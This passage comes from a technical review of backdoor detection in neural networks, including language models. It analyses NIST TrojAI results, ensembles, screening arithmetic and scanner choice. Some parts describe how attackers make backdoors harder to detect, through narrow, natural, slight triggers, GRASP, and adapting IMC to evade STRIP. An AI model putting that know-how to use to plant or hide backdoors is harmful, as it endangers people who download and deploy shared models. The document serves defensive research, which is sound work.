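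On object detectors, the two approaches tied at 0.96 in August 2022. Six months later, inversion still reached 0.93, but weight statistics fell to 0.75 and linear weight classification to 0.52, close to guessing. The best of seven versions of the linear method reached 0.56. Most teams had trouble with the later round. Ten teams had a total of 70 submissions that met the testers' selection criteria in 2022, but only Purdue had any in 2023, with ten.

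The 2022 round had two architectures and one dataset, which favoured scanners trained on reference models. The 2023 round had three architectures and mixed several datasets, including scenes from a video game and, apparently, pictures of circuit boards. It had 121 reference models, or about 40 per architecture, compared with 72 per architecture in the 2022 round. The shortage of reference models cannot be the whole explanation, because Huster and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.97 with the same linear method in the question-answering round of August 2023, which also had about 40 per architecture.

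The mixture of datasets probably mattered more. In the 2023 round, the testers found that the accuracy of weight statistics varied with the dataset and with the trigger's colour and number of sides. The dataset and most properties of the trigger barely affected Purdue's scanners. An inversion scanner searches each model separately, using clean examples from that model's task. A scanner trained on reference models has to learn what a clean model for that task looks like, and with several datasets and few models, its training set contains only a few examples of each combination.

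### Text models, control agents and malware detectors

At least one inversion scanner reached an AUC of 0.92 or higher in each of the five text rounds of 2021 and early 2022. Some inversion scanners also worked well with few reference models. Between March and April 2021, the number of reference models for sentiment classifiers fell from 1,656 to 48, but the AUC of Purdue's scanner stayed at 0.94. The AUC of Indiana University's scanner, which Reese and colleagues also list under inversion, fell from 0.95 to 0.79, so how well inversion works with few reference models depends on the scanner's design.

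Weight analysis may have worked in these rounds despite the dashes in the table. In the question-answering round of September 2021, two submissions from the International Computer Science Institute averaged 0.93, slightly above the best inversion score in the table. The institute's main method was weight statistics, although Reese and colleagues don't confirm that these two submissions used it. The inversion results also have a gap, because the inversion table omits the 2023 question-answering round, where the best score, 0.99, matches a submission from Purdue.

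Several methods worked well on control agents. In the first grid world, linear weight classification and SRI's scanner both reached 1.00. In the second, which placed the lava at random, SRI's scanner reached 1.00, weight statistics 0.95 and linear weight classification 0.89. Teams also did well on two later kinds of agent. The best submission reached 0.98 on a test set of 48 agents that had to remember an object, and almost 1.00 on a test set of 80 agents that drove a simulated vehicle.

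The malware results differed by type of input. Weight statistics reached 0.99 on PDF and Android malware detectors, which are small networks that take prepared features as input, such as the number of pages in a document or the permissions an app requests. Neither approach did better than 0.72 on the network-traffic detectors of February 2024, which are convolutional networks that take the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28-by-28 image.

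The traffic round also had only 48 training models, so its difficulty might have come from a lack of examples. A revised version the following month had 384, and NIST also randomised the network addresses in the data so that detectors could not rely on them. Three submissions from Purdue then averaged 0.81, and no other team's submission had both an AUC of at least 0.75 and a cross-entropy below 0.55. More examples may have helped, but these models were still much harder than those that read prepared features.

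Another round in August 2024 used networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. Its five best submissions had an average AUC of 0.72. Judging by the testers' figures, these scanners correctly identified about 83% of the backdoored models but also wrongly flagged about 72% of the clean ones.

On large language models, no scanner repeated the perfect scores of April 2024 in the next detection round. In October 2024, NIST tested scanners on 136 models trained to follow instructions, and every submission had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. The most likely reason is that the testers had switched from backdoors with fixed target texts to backdoors that change the content of an answer, for example by adding an advertisement.

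### Was trigger inversion the most successful approach?

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. Eight rounds in the table have scores for both trigger inversion and weight analysis. Inversion is clearly ahead in three and weight analysis in one, while the scores in the other four differ by at most 0.01.

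Two of those eight are the control rounds, where the scanner listed under inversion measures how an agent's outputs react to small changes in clean states. By the report's own account, this method does not explicitly invert triggers. Without the control rounds, inversion wins two, weight analysis wins one and three are ties. There is also little evidence about larger models. One of the two language-model scanners searches for the target and the other for memorised text, and the tables have no weight analysis result for comparison.

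Inversion was more consistent than weight analysis. Excluding entries with an asterisk, it reached an AUC of at least 0.86 in 13 of 14 rounds, compared with 7 of 10 for weight analysis. The tables also include inversion results for the first eight rounds, but no weight analysis results for those rounds. The claim is reasonable if success means working acceptably on many kinds of model, but the results do not show that inversion usually beats weight analysis on the same models.

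Results often differed more between teams using the same kind of method than between methods. On the second, third and fourth image rounds, Purdue's inversion scanners scored 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90, while Indiana University's scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61. Indiana's cross-entropy in the second round was 6.19, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 0.2% for every model. Weight analysis results varied as much. On the 2022 image classifiers, the linear method scored 0.99 and SRI's classifier of weight histograms scored 0.68.

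The scores also reflect effort and luck. Teams could submit repeatedly, and the table keeps only the best result, which favours teams that tried more versions. Time limits affected inversion more than weight analysis, which usually needs only seconds per model. Some test sets were also small, such as the 48 models in the network-traffic round of February 2024. If half of those were backdoored, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87 around an AUC of 0.72, so the methods that tied in that round could differ greatly in true performance. The gap on the 2023 object detectors is much more reliable because that round had 185 test models.

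### Using a scanner on models from another round

To see whether scanners were too specialised, the testers ran submissions from the second, third and fourth rounds on each other's models. All three rounds used image classifiers trained on artificial traffic-sign scenes, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. The testers describe the results in words:

| Scanners built for | Team | Same round | Other rounds |
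|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue | Good | Slight transfer to round 3, poor on round 4 |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Slight transfer to rounds 3 and 4 |
| Round 3 | Purdue | Good | Several good on round 2, none on round 4 |
| Round 3 | University of California San Diego | Good | Poor on rounds 2 and 4 |
| Round 3 | SRI | Slightly worse than San Diego | Slightly better than San Diego |
| Round 4 | Purdue | Good | Some good on round 2 and fair on round 3 |
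| Round 4 | SRI | Good | Poor on rounds 2 and 3 |

Purdue's later scanners worked on more rounds, which the testers considered progress, but the team had already seen those rounds. A buyer needs a scanner that works on models its developers have not seen. The closest test of this is to run an older scanner on a newer round, and no team did well on that test.

These comparisons used cross-entropy, which may make transfer look worse than it was. Some scanners may have ranked the new models well and needed only recalibration. AUC figures would show how often this happened, but the testers did not report them for these comparisons.

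The testers also checked for overfitting in the fourth round. Scanners often did better on the public training models than on the hidden test and holdout models. For example, three of Purdue's early submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet NIST's target. Scores were not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions do not seem to have inflated the leaderboard in this round.

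### Properties that make a backdoor harder to detect

The testers also studied which properties of a model affected the scanners' accuracy. For each good scanner, they trained a decision tree, a chain of simple questions about a model's properties, to predict when the scanner would be right. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that contributed to it. The following differences are among the clearest:

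| Round | Property | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Fewer than 6 classes | 73% | 83% |
| Question answering, August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | ReLU activation | 84% | 93% |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | Phrase as trigger for finding names | 32% | 86% |

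Models with few classes were harder to judge in both vision rounds. This may be because some scanners look for a class that differs from the rest, and a model with five classes has only four others for comparison. Results conflicted in the fourth image round, where Purdue's scanners were more sensitive to low class counts and SRI's to high ones.

The last row exaggerates the effect of the trigger because 32% is a detection rate (every model with that trigger is backdoored), whereas the 86% also includes verdicts on clean models. Still, scanners missed about two thirds of these backdoors. Phrase triggers were also harder to detect than single-word triggers in the 2021 question-answering round, where accuracy was 77% for models with a phrase trigger and 91% for models with a word trigger.

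On average, architecture made little difference in most rounds, though individual scanners can still be weak on a particular architecture. On the 2022 image classifiers, Indiana University's submissions correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 models but only 67% of MobileNet models. Someone with a MobileNet model would therefore need to know a scanner's accuracy on that architecture as well as its overall score.

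Photo filters were easier to detect than small patches in the same round. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without a filter. A search for a small mask doesn't work on filters, but many of the submissions probably learned from reference models instead. A filter changes the whole image and may leave a stronger trace in the weights.

Other properties had opposite effects in different rounds, so they can't be used as general rules. PDF malware detectors were harder to classify if they had seven or more layers, while Android malware detectors were harder if they had fewer than five. Object detectors with higher accuracy on triggered images were easier to classify in 2022 and harder in 2023. Training for more passes through the data made models harder to classify in several rounds but easier in the ninth.

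The figures are also less precise than they look. The reported margins of error treat each verdict as independent, although many scanners judged the same models. The 2022 object detection analysis contains about 10,000 verdicts on only 144 models. In the Android round, the finding that a low share of poisoned data makes detection harder comes from 20 verdicts, apparently all on one model. The testers estimate that the properties in the fourth image round allow about 900 million combinations, and they had around 300 of them.

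### Why some backdoors are hard for every method

The Indiana University team looked for a more general explanation in the distance between a model's normal task and its backdoor task. They treated each task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs and measured the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they share no input-output pairs.

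Let *P*(*B*) be the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it. Three other quantities affect the distance:

- β measures how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor task, relative to *P*(*B*).
- κ measures how much rarer the triggered inputs are in ordinary data than the same inputs without the trigger.
- Δ measures how much the two tasks differ on triggered inputs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap.

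If κβ is at least 1, the distance *d* satisfies

(β/*Z* − (1 − Δ)/κ) *P*(*B*) ≤ *d* ≤ (β/*Z*) *P*(*B*)

where *Z* = 1 − *P*(*B*)/κ + β*P*(*B*) makes the probabilities of the backdoor task add up to 1. The upper bound is simply the share of triggered inputs in the backdoor task. The lower bound subtracts up to the share of ordinary data that already contains the trigger.

Suppose a trigger works on every input, with β = 0.1, κ = 1,000 and Δ = 1. Then *Z* is 1.099 and the distance is 0.1 / 1.099 ≈ 0.091. If the trigger works on only a fifth of inputs, *Z* is about 1.02 and the distance falls to 0.02 / 1.02 ≈ 0.020. Someone who saw a single example could then guess which of the two tasks it came from with at most 51% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

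A common trigger can reduce the distance further. If κ is 20 and Δ is 0.5, the trigger already occurs in 1% of ordinary data, and the distance may be as low as 0.015. An attacker who wants to stay hidden should therefore choose a trigger that works only under narrow conditions, occurs naturally and changes the output only slightly. But a narrow trigger gives the attacker fewer opportunities, a common one may go off by accident, and a slight change may do little harm.

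A backdoor often affects more inputs than the attacker intended. The model may react to near-matches of the trigger, or change its answers on some inputs that contain no trigger. Both effects increase the distance and give scanners more to detect. Some attackers train the model to ignore near-matches, which has the opposite effect.

The theorem bounds the distance but not any scanner's error rate. Two models can behave almost identically and still differ internally. For example, the backdoored control agents avoided lava in normal use but could be detected from their derivatives. A small distance therefore makes a backdoor hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, but weights, gradients or activations may still reveal it.

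It is unclear from the TrojAI data whether the theory predicts detection in practice. A higher share of poisoned examples should raise β and make a backdoor easier to find. In the revised network-traffic round, accuracy was 94% for models with at least 15,000 poisoned examples and 62% for those with fewer. But in the 2021 question-answering round, models with more poisoned examples were harder to classify. For the fourth image round, the testers describe detection as harder when the trigger is in more of the data, but they also list low trigger shares among the hard cases.

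An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade one kind of search. GRASP, an attack from Indiana University, changes how a model responds to inputs close to the triggered ones, so that gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger. The team reports that this defeats gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor easier to counter by other means. A backdoor can therefore be very hard for one kind of scanner to detect for reasons unrelated to the distance between the tasks.

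### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker does not always need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples. We can learn little about weak backdoors from most TrojAI results, because NIST usually required strong ones. In the 2023 question-answering round, for instance, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure of answer quality, both with and without the trigger.

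The exceptions are the testers' retests on models that NIST had left out. For question answering, the testers still required good answers on clean inputs but dropped the requirement for triggered inputs. Weak backdoors had little effect on the median question-answering scanner, but they made some of the language-model scanners perform much worse.

How the methods work may explain this contrast. The language-model scanners mostly look for text that the model continues with great confidence, and a weakly learned target may never reach that confidence. Weight analysis was among the strongest methods on question-answering models, and poisoned training may leave traces in the weights even if the trigger often fails. Performance can drop much more for scanners that depend on the model's behaviour, as it did for MM-BD on image classifiers whose trigger rarely worked.

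The leftover models are not ideal for this experiment because some may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose, according to the collection's catalogue entry, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). A scanner might then react to the poor training instead of the weak backdoor. A cleaner test would use models trained to the same general quality and vary only how often the trigger works.

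In the testers' study of activations in language models, attack success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how well their classifiers recognised an active backdoor. But the position of the target text had an even stronger effect and was related to success rate, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Among backdoors whose target always came directly after the trigger in training, the correlation fell to 0.48. Among those whose target could appear anywhere later in the text, it was −0.20, so the more reliable backdoors were, if anything, slightly harder to recognise.

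## Combining methods

No kind of scanner catches every backdoor, but one may find a backdoor that another misses, so it makes sense to use several on the same model. A user can average their scores or flag the model if any of them flags it. To screen many models, a user can run a method that needs little compute on all of them, then run a more compute-intensive one only on those that look suspicious.

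These designs can produce different results for the same model. Suppose weight analysis gives a model a 0.2 probability of being backdoored, trigger inversion gives it 0.9, and the alarm threshold is 0.5 throughout. The average is 0.55, which is just high enough to flag the model. The "any method" rule also flags it, because the inversion score is above the threshold. But if weight analysis is used as a screen, the model passes and inversion never runs on it.

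### Averaging the scores

A plain average limits the damage from a bad scanner. If the model in the example is backdoored, the cross-entropy penalty is 1.61 for weight analysis and 0.11 for inversion, a mean of 0.86. The averaged score of 0.55 has a penalty of only 0.60. An averaged probability never does worse than the mean penalty of its members, because the cross-entropy penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. It can still do much worse than the best member, as it does here.

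A plain average also gives weak and strong scanners the same influence. In a study of the first nine TrojAI rounds, Reese and colleagues tried to learn better weights from labelled models. They already had each submission's score for each model, so they didn't have to rerun any scanners. They treated every submission as a separate scanner and kept those with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test models, which left 5 to 20 per round.

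They combined the scores in two ways. LASSO is a linear regression that gives each scanner's score *s*ᵢ a weight βᵢ:

combined score = β₀ + β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + …

It chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …). The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful scanners to exactly zero, so LASSO also selects which scanners to use. The other method first compresses the scores into a few summary values and then passes them to a support vector machine (SVM), which can fit more complicated relationships but needs every scanner in the set. These are the cross-entropies, where lower is better:

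| Round | Scanners combined | Test: best single | Test: better ensemble | Holdout: best single | Holdout: LASSO | Holdout: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
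| 6 | 7 | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble performed best on the test models in every round. This is weak evidence for combining methods, because the testers appear to have fitted the ensembles on those same models. On the holdout models, an ensemble performed best in only five of the nine rounds, and its lead in the first round was far too small to be meaningful.

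The "best single" column for the holdout models is based on scores that a user wouldn't have when choosing a scanner. Using the scanner that did best on the test models instead doesn't change the count. It only makes LASSO's win in the first round clearer, at 0.221 against 0.281.

The report is inconsistent about the sixth round. According to its discussion, both ensembles beat the single scanners on the holdout models, but in its table both did worse than two Purdue submissions, which scored 0.296 and 0.305.

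The testers also measured how much each cross-entropy changed between the test and holdout models. The mean change was 13.83% for the best single scanners, 51.17% for LASSO and 59.90% for the SVM. They concluded that the ensembles were overfitting and that single scanners were currently more reliable.

These averages exaggerate the problem somewhat. LASSO's average is high mainly because its cross-entropy changed by 91% to 168% in three rounds, while its median change was 19%. The final score also matters more to a user than the size of the change, and a large change can still leave a good score. In the fifth round, the SVM's cross-entropy doubled from 0.087 to 0.179 but was still well below the best single scanner's 0.241.

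Holdout results for some scanners were missing in the first, second and ninth rounds, which may have hurt the ensembles in the second and ninth, two of the four rounds where they failed. Variety among the scanners may matter too. In those same two rounds, the five best scanners on the test models all came from Purdue. In the first and fifth rounds, where an ensemble won, the top five came from four teams. The other five rounds had two teams in the top five and gave mixed results. Nine rounds are too few to show that variety helps, but there is good reason to expect that it does.

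### Condorcet's jury theorem

The testers based their hopes for ensembles on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a jury make their mistakes independently, and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of 3, 92% of the time in a jury of 11, and almost always in a jury of 101.

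Scanners are not equally good, so the testers used a weighted version:

*D* = *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + …

Here *X*ᵢ is 1 if scanner *i* votes "backdoored" and −1 if it votes "clean", and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The ensemble flags the model if *D* is positive. If the votes are independent and both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the best weight for a scanner that is right with probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A scanner that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker scanners to outvote the stronger one. Reese and colleagues cite an extension of the theorem to voters of unequal ability and expected it to hold "almost surely" for their ensembles, but the holdout results did not support this.

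The weak point of combining scanners is the assumption that their errors are independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors' votes are usually linked because they all respond to the same body of evidence. Misleading evidence can then mislead the whole jury, however large it is. Scanners also share evidence, since they all examine the same weights and usually the same clean examples. If a clean model has a natural trigger, several inversion scanners may find it and all raise a false alarm.

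Suppose that for half of all models, every scanner reacts to the same feature and gives the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. For the other half, each scanner is also right 70% of the time, but the mistakes are independent. Even combining an unlimited number of scanners would give the right answer only 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85% of the time.

In the nine rounds, the average correlation between two scanners' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Every round had at least one pair of scanners with a correlation above 0.95, and in most cases these were probably two versions of one team's scanner. The testers suggest that such scanners make similar errors and that an ensemble can amplify these errors instead of cancelling them.

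However, they correlated the scores rather than the errors, and two good scanners will agree most of the time because both are right. If two scanners answer only yes or no, are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their answers on an evenly split collection will have a correlation of 0.64. The reported correlations are higher, so the scanners probably did share some errors, but much of the agreement may reflect accuracy. Calculating the correlation separately for clean and backdoored models would remove this effect.

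The clean models provide more direct evidence. About 7% of those in the first twelve rounds were misjudged by at least half of the teams' best scanners. If five teams each had a false alarm rate of 10% and made independent mistakes, three or more would flag the same clean model less than 1% of the time. The comparison is rough because the number of teams varied, and in a round with only two teams, one scanner's mistake would have been enough to make up half.

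### Random forests with scanners from several teams

Another TrojAI study in the same report used random forests to combine scanners and got better results. It covered the third round, with 17 scanners from three teams, and the sixth, with seven scanners from two of those teams. The testers fitted the forests on the scanners' scores for the test models and evaluated them on the holdout models.

One decision tree from the third round first checked the score from a Team A scanner that returned only 0.1 or 0.9. If the score was 0.1, the tree checked the score from a Team C scanner. If that second score was at most 0.67, the tree gave the model a 96% (130/136) probability of being clean. A single tree easily overfits, so the testers averaged the predictions of 1,024 trees, each fitted on a different random sample of the models.

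Running 17 scanners on every model is expensive, so the testers also looked for a smaller set. A tree splits models by whether a score is above or below a cutoff, so only the order of the scores matters. If one scanner gives four models 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, they rank the models identically and a tree needs only one of them. The testers grouped scanners with similar rankings, took the best from each group, and removed those whose scores they could shuffle without making the forest much less accurate. In the third round, they also adjusted the selection by hand to balance the teams. These are the cross-entropies on the holdout models:

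| Scanners in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.148 (17 scanners) | 0.203 (7 scanners) |
| Smaller set | 0.149 (5 scanners) | 0.218 (4 scanners) |
| Team A only | 0.295 | none eligible |
| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |
| For comparison: best single scanner | 0.293 | 0.296 |

In the sixth round, LASSO and the SVM had done worse than the best single scanner, but a forest with the same number of scanners, chosen by the same cutoff, did much better. The scanners therefore contained complementary information, and the earlier failure was due to how the testers combined them.

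Part of the improvement may be calibration, because a forest learns how likely a backdoor is when a particular scanner gives a score of 0.7. Neither study reports AUC, which would show whether the ranking improved too. But forests built from one team's scanners could also learn this calibration, and they did clearly worse than forests built from several teams' scanners. Scanners from different teams therefore seem to add something that more versions of one team's scanner do not.

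Adding scanners to an ensemble can increase its worst-case error. The testers refitted the forests 1,000 times on random subsets of the sixth-round data. The worst cross-entropy was 0.499 with all seven scanners and 0.327 with the smaller set of four.

The study covered only two rounds, and neither was among the three in which the earlier ensembles did worst. It doesn't name the teams or state their methods, so it cannot show whether combining weight analysis with trigger inversion works better than combining two inversion scanners. Like LASSO and the SVM, a forest needs labelled models similar to the suspect one. Neither study reports results for a plain average, which needs no fitting and so cannot overfit.

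### Screening when backdoors are rare

All these ensembles run several scanners on every model. Screening avoids this by running the slower method only on models that the faster one flags. Suppose a repository has 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored. A fast screen, such as weight analysis, catches 95% of the backdoored models and raises false alarms on 10% of the clean ones. Trigger inversion catches 90% and raises false alarms on 2%.

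The screen flags 9.5 backdoored models on average and 99 clean ones, so about 109 models go on to inversion. If the two methods make independent errors, inversion confirms 90% of the 9.5 and wrongly confirms 2% of the 99. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Design | Models that need inversion | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0 | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
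| Inversion alone | 1,000 | 9.0 | 20 | 31% |
| Screen, then inversion | 109 | 8.6 | 2 | 81% |
| Alarm if either method flags the model | 892 | 9.95 | 117 | 8% |

Compared with inversion alone, screening models first cuts both inversion runs and false alarms by about 90%, but it misses about one more backdoor per 2,000 models. The "any method" rule misses almost no backdoors, but it produces both methods' false alarms. It also saves little computing time, because inversion still has to check every model that the screen passes.

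The same arithmetic applies to medical testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on testing for neglected tropical diseases, recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and confirming positive results with a highly specific one, as in HIV testing. The second test can be more expensive because fewer people need it. Swapping the two tests would give the same final result but cost more. The screen has to be sensitive because a backdoored model that passes it is not checked again. Suppose the user lowers the screen's threshold so that it catches 99% of backdoored models but flags 30% of clean ones. Then 307 models need inversion, and the two stages together catch 8.9 backdoors with 6 false alarms.

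The best design depends on how common backdoors are. If 500 of the 1,000 models were backdoored, as in a typical TrojAI collection, the "any method" rule would catch 497.5 of them with only 59 false alarms, while screening followed by inversion would catch 427.5 with one false alarm. Someone who tested both designs on such a collection could easily prefer the "any method" rule, then find it almost unusable on ordinary downloads, where backdoors are rarer.

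The calculation is easy to repeat for other cases using odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by the method's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, which is 9.5 for the screen and 45 for inversion. With 10 backdoored models in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9.5 × 45 / 99 ≈ 4.3 to 1 after both alarms, a probability of 81%. If only one model in 10,000 is backdoored, the probability after both alarms is 4%.

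Real backdoors may be even rarer. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, found five malicious models. The main campaign hid Windows malware at the end of the model file and altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt. These attacks did not put a backdoor into the weights, so they give only a rough idea of how rare known tampering is. If backdoors in weights were equally rare, the two-stage check would catch about four of the five and raise about 6,500 false alarms.

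### When both methods make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume that a false alarm from one method makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. If the methods have false positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the share of clean models that both of them flag is

*f*₁*f*₂ + *c*

where *c* is the covariance of their errors on clean models. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the methods tend to be wrong about the same models. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, uses this correction for pairs of tests. In the example, *f*₁*f*₂ is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or about 2 of the 990 clean models. A modest overlap changes the result a lot:

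| Share of inversion's false alarms that the screen also flags | Correlation of errors on clean models | False alarms after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 10 |
| 100% | 0.43 | 20 |

A correlation of only 0.19 makes false alarms five times as common. In the last row, the screen saves computing time but doesn't prevent any of inversion's false alarms.

Correlation has much less effect on the number of backdoors that the two stages catch. That number must be between 8.5 and 9, and it is highest when the screen misses only backdoors that inversion would also miss. Under the "any method" rule, correlation hurts detection. If inversion catches only backdoors that the screen has already caught, the number caught falls from 9.95 to 9.5, the same as with the screen alone.

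*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical studies commonly assume that tests' errors are independent, partly because manufacturers don't usually report how they are related. Someone combining backdoor scanners has the same problem. To measure how often two methods raise false alarms on the same models, the user has to run both on the same large set of clean models. With 100 clean models, inversion would raise only about two false alarms, far too few to tell whether the screen tends to flag the same models.

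### Attackers who adapt to one defence

A combination may also be harder for an attacker to evade. Pang, Zhang and colleagues built *TROJANZOO*, a platform that runs many attacks and defences on image classifiers under the same conditions. One of the defences is STRIP, which checks each input while the model is in use instead of scanning the model itself. It blends the input with clean images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If they barely change, the input probably contains a trigger that overrides the rest of the image.

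Neural Cleanse and STRIP had different weaknesses. The table gives the anomaly index that Neural Cleanse assigned to the target class, where values above 2 are suspicious, and the share of triggered inputs that STRIP caught with a 5% false alarm rate:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, with a fixed trigger | 3.08 | 7% |
| Latent Backdoor, built to survive fine-tuning | 2.12 | 91% |
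| IMC, which optimises the trigger and model together | 1.66 | 99% |
| A separate module added to the network | 0.04 | 10% |

Using Neural Cleanse and STRIP together would cover more attacks than either alone. Neural Cleanse would flag the BadNets model, whose triggers STRIP mostly misses. It would not flag the IMC model, but STRIP catches nearly all of that model's triggers. The added module evades both methods, though NEO, another input filter, caught 64% of its triggers.

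The researchers then adapted IMC to evade STRIP by training the model to respond to the full trigger but not to faint versions of it. With a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, this lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. But ABS, which looks for individual neurons that strongly raise the score of one class, flagged a model trained this way. Pang and colleagues suggest that the adaptation made the model more susceptible to ABS, and conclude that combining different kinds of defence may help against attackers who adapt.

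The evidence is thin because it comes from one attack and one pair of defences. ABS reported backdoors in all ten classes, although the attack had only one target. It did the same after the researchers retrained a backdoored model to remove its backdoor, so it may have been detecting side effects of the extra training. The researchers also showed that an attacker can adapt to ABS, but they did not test an attack adapted to both defences. Hardening a backdoor against trigger inversion does not necessarily make it easier to find by weight analysis.

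### Two-stage checks for language models

Staged checks suit language models because running these models takes a lot of compute. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider it impractical for thousands of adapters. The scanner Microsoft presented in February 2026 already works in stages, using leaked text to narrow its search for triggers.

Lelle combined a weight statistic with a behavioural test, which runs the adapted model on a set of probe prompts. The behavioural test depends on the choice of prompts, but it worked on other model sizes, model families and adapter ranks without new settings. The weight statistic needs no prompts but must be calibrated for each base model. The combination was less sensitive to the choice of prompts than the behavioural test alone.

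The prompts did not have to contain the exact trigger, because an adapter trained to respond to one RFC reference (a citation of a numbered internet standard) also responded to others. Prompts without any such reference could still miss the backdoor, leaving only the weight statistic to detect it. Combining the prompts with the weight statistic would add little on the larger Qwen model, where the statistic barely separated clean adapters from backdoored ones.

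Security companies have also begun to propose staged checks. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* proposed a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. It is a vendor's account of its own method, so it is better evidence of commercial interest in staged checks than of their accuracy.

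## How to choose a method for a given model

The choice of backdoor scanner depends mostly on what the user has besides the model, such as reference models, a trusted base or clean inputs. Before running it, the user should check the file for ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. Neither check replaces the other. A backdoor scanner would probably have passed the malicious files on Hugging Face, because their weights contained no backdoor.

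### Eight questions

The early questions rule out whole groups of methods, and the later ones help to choose among the rest.

1. Are the weights available? Weight analysis, gradients and attention all require the model file, and so does Microsoft's leak-based scanner. With only an interface, the user can search for hidden outputs if it returns probabilities. Otherwise the user can only try inputs and look at the answers.

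2. What does the model output? If it chooses from a fixed list of classes, trigger inversion can try each class as the target. Object detectors need a search that also covers vanishing and misplaced boxes, control agents suit response analysis, and models that write free text need a search for hidden outputs or leaked training data. A model that answers questions about pictures may have a trigger in two parts, one in the image and one in the text, and a search for either part alone will fail. Reese and colleagues describe a method called TIJO that searches for both together. It raised the AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

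3. Is there a trusted base model? If so, the user should start with the weight difference. A base model from the same unknown uploader as the suspect does not count as trusted.

4. How many reference models are there, and how similar are they? Linear weight classification needs about 50 per architecture, token scoring about six clean fine-tuned models, and trigger inversion a few labelled models at most. The training recipe matters too. Reese and colleagues found that many scanners coped with changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. A user without reference models can make substitutes from the suspect itself. In one of TrojAI's most successful methods for this situation, a team trained "student" networks to imitate the suspect and compared the sizes of their weights, because students of a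 backdoored model differ from it in unusual ways.

5. Are there clean inputs? Trigger inversion usually needs a handful per class, plus some more for checking the result. An image classifier without any leaves weight analysis, the maximum-margin test (MM-BD) and TRODO with substitute images.

6. How much computing time is there per model? At 278 seconds each, K-Arm would need 77 hours to check 1,000 image classifiers one after another, so a fast weight check should come first. With a single model to check, the user can usually afford the slower method as well.

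7. Must other people be able to test the result? A vendor can dismiss a bare score. Trigger inversion and the leak-based scanner can supply a trigger to try. BAIT supplies the target text, which is also useful evidence but doesn't tell anyone how to produce it.

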